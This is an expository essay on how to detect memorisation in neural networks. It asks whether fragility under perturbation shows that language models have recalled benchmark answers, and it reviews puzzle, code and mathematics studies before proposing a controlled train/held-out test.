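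A study of image generators suggests that loss curvature may be a poor predictor of memorisation for individual examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on small sets of photographs. With enough training, the models began to reproduce their training images. At about that point, the average curvature at unseen images diverged from the average at training images. The loss on unseen images did not reveal the copying, since on ImageNet it kept falling throughout. But once copying was common, the curvature at a particular training image did not predict how often the model copied it.

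High memorisation scores also have more than one cause. The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes research in which memorising unusual examples hardly helped stability, and memorising those that resemble a wrong class blurred the boundary between classes and made the network less stable. *APEX* (2026) notes that what memorisation means for robustness depends on whether the example is unusual or its label is wrong.

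### Four points and two comparisons

Suppose a network trained to recognise handwritten digits correctly classifies two neat 1s and two oddly written 7s that could pass for 1s. One of the 1s and one of the 7s were in its training set. The distances below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the evidence.

| Digit | In the training set? | Memorisation score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
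| Neat 1 (typical member) | Yes | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Neat 1 (typical unseen point) | No | None | 1.2 |
| Odd 7 (fitted outlier) | Yes | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Odd 7 (unseen outlier) | No | None | 0.1 |

Members are more stable than unseen digits, with an average distance from the boundary of 0.95 compared with 0.65. This also holds within each kind of digit. But of the two members, the one with the high memorisation score is much closer to the boundary. Both findings can hold because training on a digit moves the boundary moderately farther from it, while the difference in distance between a typical digit and an outlier is larger.

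With a perturbation budget of 0.5, an attacker can change the network's answer on both 7s but on neither 1. One of the 7s is a memorised outlier, and the other was not in the training set. Because both are fragile, fragility would be a reasonable sign of a high memorisation score only if we already knew that all the digits came from the training set.

A membership test with a single cut-off has the opposite problem. If we guess that every digit at a distance of more than 1 from the boundary was in the training set, we wrongly include the unseen 1 and miss the memorised 7. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) makes the same objection to using one cut-off for the loss, because a model can have a low loss on some examples it hasn't trained on and a high loss on others. The paper instead compares how models trained with and without an example behave on it.

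In the table, this means comparing the trained 7's distance with what it would have been if the network had never seen that digit. If the unseen distance were 0.1, like the other 7's, 0.4 would be unusually large. The digit is fragile compared with most digits but stable for such an odd one. Xu uses a similar idea, with slightly shifted copies of an image showing roughly how the network would treat that image if it had not trained on it. This comparison may also explain why Choquette-Choo and colleagues could always identify members more precisely when they looked only at outliers.

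The order of the distances in the table is typical of ordinary training, but it has exceptions. A model can fit an outlier and still be stable around it, as the nearest-neighbour rule is around every CIFAR-10 training image, including the mislabelled ones. Adversarial training can also produce this combination, since it makes networks more stable around their training examples and seems to make them memorise more of those examples. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) estimated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that they were generally higher under adversarial training than under ordinary training.

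## Does failure on slightly changed questions show that a language model has memorised them?

If a language model has memorised the answer to a question and has no method for working it out, it should fail when someone changes the question. Researchers have used this reasoning to measure memorisation in logic puzzles, programming tasks and mathematics. Models do sometimes fail for this reason, but they can also fail because the changed question is harder than the original or because their method works only some of the time.

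### Evidence that memorised text is fragile

Djiré and colleagues illustrate the idea with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had it complete a Shakespeare poem it had memorised and a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. As they corrupted the prompts, its performance dropped abruptly on the poem but gradually on the BBC text.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, made a larger comparison with Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They took about 10,000 passages from that text, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first half, reproduced more than half of the neighbouring pairs of tokens in the second half. They then replaced 30 of the 32 tokens in the first half. In the largest model, the share of reproduced pairs fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by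 0.01 for the others.

These figures exaggerate the contrast. Most of the other passages started with scores near zero, so their scores could not fall much. With 30 of 32 tokens replaced, too little of the passage is left to expect anyone to continue it correctly. The result shows that exact recall depends on the prompt, but we need a different comparison for questions that a model could answer either by recall or by a method.

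### A score for logic puzzles

Xie and colleagues proposed a score that combines two quantities. Accuracy is the share of puzzles that a model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. The score is

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio}) = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

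If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of them after the change, the consistency ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.36. Xie and colleagues call this a memorisation score, but Feldman's score of the same name compares models trained with and without an example. "Local-inconsistency score" is a clearer name for Xie and colleagues' measure.

The test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves lie. In one example, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that both of them are knights, the only solution is that both are.

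A program generates the puzzles and solves them by trying every combination of roles. To alter a puzzle, it replaces one person's whole statement or one small part of it, and keeps trying until the new puzzle has a single solution that differs from the old one. It can also change only the wording, for example by using unusual names or listing the statements in a different order.

The researchers fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on puzzles with two to eight people, usually with 1,000 training puzzles for each number of people. They trained some models on only the questions and answers, and others on the reasoning steps as well. GPT-4o mini fit nearly all of its training puzzles.

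On training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5. It was higher for harder puzzles, and generally higher for Llama than for GPT-4o mini. Changing the logic raised it more than changing the wording did. Scores on test puzzles were generally lower. We would expect all of these results if the models relied on recall for puzzles they found difficult.

### How a partly reliable method affects the score

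The score can differ between training and test puzzles even when the model is equally consistent on both. On three-person puzzles, Xie and colleagues found similar consistency ratios for the two sets. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 for both, and the model solves 100% of the training puzzles and 60% of the test puzzles. The scores are then

$$1.00 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.40 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.60 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

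The difference comes entirely from accuracy. The model can't have memorised any test puzzles, yet it scores 0.24 on them. If a method solves each puzzle with probability *p*, independently of whether it solved a similar one, its score on new puzzles is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0.5, at 0.25, so a score of up to 0.25 doesn't require memorisation.

The score can also identify the wrong puzzles as the ones that needed recall. Suppose the model has a method that works 60% of the time and has also memorised the answers to 100 training puzzles. It solves all 100 originals but fails on 40 of the altered versions. The total is right, because the method alone would have missed 40 of the originals, but those are mostly different puzzles. Of the 40 puzzles the model fails after the change, the method would have solved 24 in their original form, so the model needed recall for only the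 other 16.

The results on harder puzzles fit recall better. On puzzles with five or eight people, consistency was generally lower for solved training puzzles than for solved test puzzles. Part of this difference may come from selection, since a model that solves only some of the test puzzles probably solves the easier ones, and their altered versions are probably easier too. But a model that solves difficult puzzles only when they were in its training set is relying on those puzzles in some way, and the gap between its training and test accuracy shows this without altered puzzles.

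Memorising training puzzles also didn't stop the models from learning a method. As training went on, the local-inconsistency score rose, but the models became more consistent on the training puzzles they solved. Both can happen because the score also rises with accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 100% while consistency rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

The models also got better at solving new puzzles. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Llama improved even when every training answer had at least one person's role wrong. Recalling those answers couldn't have helped it, so it must have learned something from the roles that were right. GPT-4o mini didn't improve on five-person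 puzzles when all the training answers were wrong, but it did when half of them were.

Some changes produce a high score for reasons mostly unrelated to memorisation. When the researchers changed the puzzles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's score on training puzzles was about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models tend to treat knights as truthful. A model with that tendency would also fail on puzzles it had never seen, so the researchers focused on the other changes.

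The researchers also tried to predict which of the training puzzles a model had solved it would fail after a change. The length of the text helped predict this, but longer puzzles may be harder to solve by any method, so the link could reflect difficulty as much as memorisation.

### Sensitivity in code-writing models

Djiré and colleagues tested the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis, according to which memorised content causes a sharp drop in performance when the input changes. They used eight open code-writing models from 2024 or earlier, and 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in words, they paraphrased the description. For tasks that start from code, they gave the variables random new names. They made five versions of increasing strength and collected several answers to each. If *P*ⱼ is the average performance at level *j*, with 0 for the original, then

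$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(P_j - P_{j+1})$$

A model that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.16, while one that falls the same distance in one step has a sensitivity of 0.8. The measure is therefore higher for sudden drops, as the hypothesis requires. However, the largest of five noisy differences is usually above zero even when the changes have no effect.

| Task | Sensitivity |
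|---|---|
| Describing code in words | Medians below 0.3 |
| Writing code | Mostly below 0.4, but about 0.8 for StarCoder on the APPS benchmark |
| Writing tests for code | Medians of 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing code | 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, 0.5 to 0.8 on the other benchmarks |
| Finding security flaws | Below 0.1 on CVEFixes, 0.4 to 0.8 on the other benchmarks |

StarCoder's unusually high sensitivity on APPS is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers treat it as a possible sign of contamination, and they list APPS among StarCoder's training data. But they also list CodeContest, another coding benchmark, and StarCoder's sensitivity was unusually high only on APPS. Including a benchmark in the training data was therefore not enough to make the model unusually sensitive on it.

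All eight models were more sensitive to changes when writing tests than when writing code. It would be odd if every model had memorised the test-writing benchmarks more thoroughly, and Djiré and colleagues conclude that test writing is harder to generalise on. That would be an example of a knowledge gap, which they name as a cause of high sensitivity besides memorisation.

Low sensitivity is just as hard to interpret. Many researchers suspect that Defects4J and CVEFixes leaked into training data, yet the models were unusually stable on both. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from these datasets, or may instead have seen items so many times, in slightly different copies, that they tolerate small changes without having learned anything more general. Adversarially trained image networks can likewise be stable around randomly labelled images that they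 must have memorised. A model that labels every program "vulnerable" would also have a sensitivity of zero without having learned anything about security.

If knowledge gaps can cause high sensitivity and duplication can cause low sensitivity, we can't tell from sensitivity alone what a model has memorised. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully know what the models were trained on, so they can't make definite claims about leaks.

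### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Paraphrasing a question and changing its numbers test for different failures. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out what memorisation predicts in each case. A model that works out the answer should still be right after a paraphrase, while one that depends on the exact wording may fail. If a small edit changes the question's meaning, a model that relies on recall may give the original answer when it should give a new one.

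| Change | Correct response | Failure that suggests recall | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer (new wording, names or order) | The same answer | The model loses the answer | Unclear wording, general sensitivity to phrasing |
| Alters the answer (new numbers or facts) | A new answer | The model repeats the old answer | A harder question, a calculation error |

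Two kinds of failure suggest that a model is recalling an answer. It may stop answering correctly when a question is paraphrased, which makes it too sensitive to the change, or it may repeat its old answer after the facts in the question have changed, which makes it not sensitive enough. Only the first resembles an adversarial example, in which the correct answer stays the same. Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction between their changes to the logic of a puzzle and adversarial attacks on text.

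When a change alters the correct answer, it therefore matters which wrong answer the model gives, but the local-inconsistency score counts all wrong answers alike. A puzzle with two people has four possible answers, so a wrong guess will match the old answer about a third of the time. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model repeats the old answer to an altered AIME problem, the match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

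*Beyond Compression* (2026) includes both kinds of change in one test. The test uses 100 competition problems, including 30 each from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, and adds three paraphrases, three versions with rearranged numbers and five translations of each. A model answers each original 48 times and each altered version 16 times. The repetition helps distinguish a model that always solves the original from one that happened to get it right once.

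### What altered mathematics benchmarks show

The best-known altered benchmark is GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper tested 25 models, reported that scores consistently fell, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Those models are now out of date, and later work has weakened the conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight.

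Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in GSM8K, although GSM-Symbolic's creators had said otherwise. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model had seen the original questions. The models whose performance did change failed in different ways, such as making arithmetic errors or losing track of which number belonged to which quantity.

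Competition problems are even harder to alter without changing their difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a problem's numbers also changes its mathematical constraints. A triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 has an area of 84, but if the longest side is 16, the area is no longer a whole number, and a shortcut may stop working. Other benchmarks change more than the numbers. MATH-Perturb includes versions that need a different solution method, and *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a number in the question, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Failure on these may show that a model can't adapt its method rather than that it has none.

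*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful attempt to separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. A language model turned each problem into a template, a generator of suitable values and a program that computes the answer. The program had to reproduce the answer to the original problem. Experts checked and accepted all 220 altered competition problems. The researchers then tested 16 models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

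| Benchmark | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects the models' familiarity with the problems. GSM8K circulates widely but is easy, so the models don't need to recall its answers. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME, but fewer people use it. Only the AIME problems are both hard and well known, and scores on the older AIME set, which had more time to spread, dropped twice as far as scores on the newer one. The pattern was similar when two other language models wrote the altered versions.

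This comparison of drops is much better evidence than a single drop, but it doesn't rule out differences in difficulty. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so if new numbers made four of them too hard for the models, every model's score could fall by up to 13 points, nearly the whole drop for 2024. The researchers' margin of error, from 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences between models and doesn't account for chance in which problems became harder. In one of their examples, a model wrongly carried over an assumption about a square grid from the original problem. The model may have remembered the original solution, or the new grid may have required a more general argument.

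Beyond-AIME is also an imperfect control. The models started at 58% there, so gains on altered problems that turned out easier could offset losses on those that turned out harder. On AIME 2024 they started at 84%, which left more room for scores to fall than to rise. Even so, familiarity with the original problems plausibly explains at least part of the AIME 2024 drop, especially for models such as MiniMax M2, which lost 29 points, much more than others lost on the same altered problems.

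*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for contamination without altering any questions. It uses models' scores on an older benchmark, MATH-500, to predict their scores on AIME 2025. If the AIME 2025 problems had leaked, models released after the competition should do better than predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and a modest effect remains possible.

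Fresh questions provide the clearest evidence about the newest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, which creates questions every month from newly published mathematics papers. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to 90% of the questions without internet access. The papers were so new that the model is unlikely to have trained on them. So even if it has memorised answers from older benchmarks, it also has methods that work on new research-level problems.

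Dekoninck and colleagues report that models nearly always do about as well on questions from before their release as on later ones. But Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64% on the September questions to 46% on the October ones, while four other models fell by between 1 and 7 points. With about 50 questions a month, a difference like this could easily be chance. The platform has retired its competition benchmarks because models were close to the maximum score and the problems might have leaked.

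### How many fragile questions are memorised ones?

Even if memorised questions are more fragile than others, most fragile questions may not be memorised. Suppose a model answers 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and has memorised 10% of them without having a method. It fails on altered versions of 80% of the memorised questions and 40% of the rest. Then 80 memorised questions and 360 others are fragile, and the share of fragile questions that are memorised is

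$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.08}{0.44} \approx 18\%$$

Fragility has raised the probability that a question is memorised from 10% to 18%. This is evidence of memorisation, but more than four in five fragile questions are not memorised.

A 40% failure rate on questions the model hasn't memorised is plausible, since a method that works 60% of the time would produce it. Even neural networks with random weights can be unstable, so instability doesn't require memorisation. The next table shows how the result depends on the three assumptions.

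| Questions memorised | Fragile among memorised | Fragile among the rest | Fragile questions that are memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 8% |

Inferring memorisation from fragility works well when memorisation is common or when questions the model hasn't memorised are rarely fragile. In the last row, memorised questions are more stable than the rest, so fragility is evidence against memorisation. Heavy duplication in the training data might have this effect. Image classifiers are also often more stable around training images than around unseen ones. Researchers therefore need to measure fragility on questions the model hasn't seen in order to interpret it on questions the model may have seen.

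### A sound test

The best way to do this is to control what the model trains on:

1. Collect questions from one source and choose half of them at random for training. Keep the other half out of the training data, along with all close copies.
2. Make altered versions of both halves by the same procedure, and keep them out of the training data too. Treat changes that keep the answer separately from changes that alter it.
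3. Train the model, then have it answer every version several times.
4. Compare the drop from original to altered questions in the two halves.

Random selection makes the two halves equally difficult on average, and the changes should make both harder by about the same amount. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Questions | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
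| Not in the training data | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The second row shows that 10 points of the 25-point drop would have occurred without training on the questions, so someone who tested only the training questions could attribute too much of the drop to memorisation. Training raised accuracy on the originals by 20 points, from 75% to 95%, but raised accuracy on the altered versions by only 5. The other 15 points are a gain that doesn't carry over to similar questions, which is what recall without a method would produce.

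Researchers need all four accuracies because a drop can be small just because the model did badly to begin with, as with the unmemorised Pythia passages. Studying only the questions that a model got right once is also risky. Some of those answers were lucky, so the model will do worse on altered versions even if they are no harder.

Xie and colleagues had most of what this test needs. They knew which puzzles the models had trained on, drew the test puzzles from the same generator and altered both sets in the same way. This makes their finding of similar consistency on the training and test sets of three-person puzzles very useful. A high score on the training puzzles alone would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

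For most leading models, only the developers know the training data. Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing an older set of problems with one published after every model's training data ended. Familiarity with the original problems should cause accuracy to drop on the altered versions only for the older set. But the problems were not randomly assigned to the two sets, so one set may be harder to alter than the other. Testing a model whose training ended before both sets appeared would help, since any difference between its two drops in accuracy must come from the problems.

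A test like this shows how much recall contributes across a group of questions, but not which individual answers depend on it. One alternative is to look inside the model. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, collected 100 well-known texts that a small Pythia model could recite, such as speeches and Bible passages, and matched each with a similar text that it couldn't. The activity of a single unit distinguished memorised tokens from the others with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used another unit to label two million tokens from a larger collection and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier's 99.9% accuracy measures its agreement with the unit that supplied the labels, so it isn't an independent check.

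Slonski reports that altering the activity the method identified also suppressed recitation without harming the model's overall performance. This evidence of memorisation doesn't depend on fragility. However, it concerns text that a model can recite word for word, and a model that can recite a mathematics problem may also know how to solve it.
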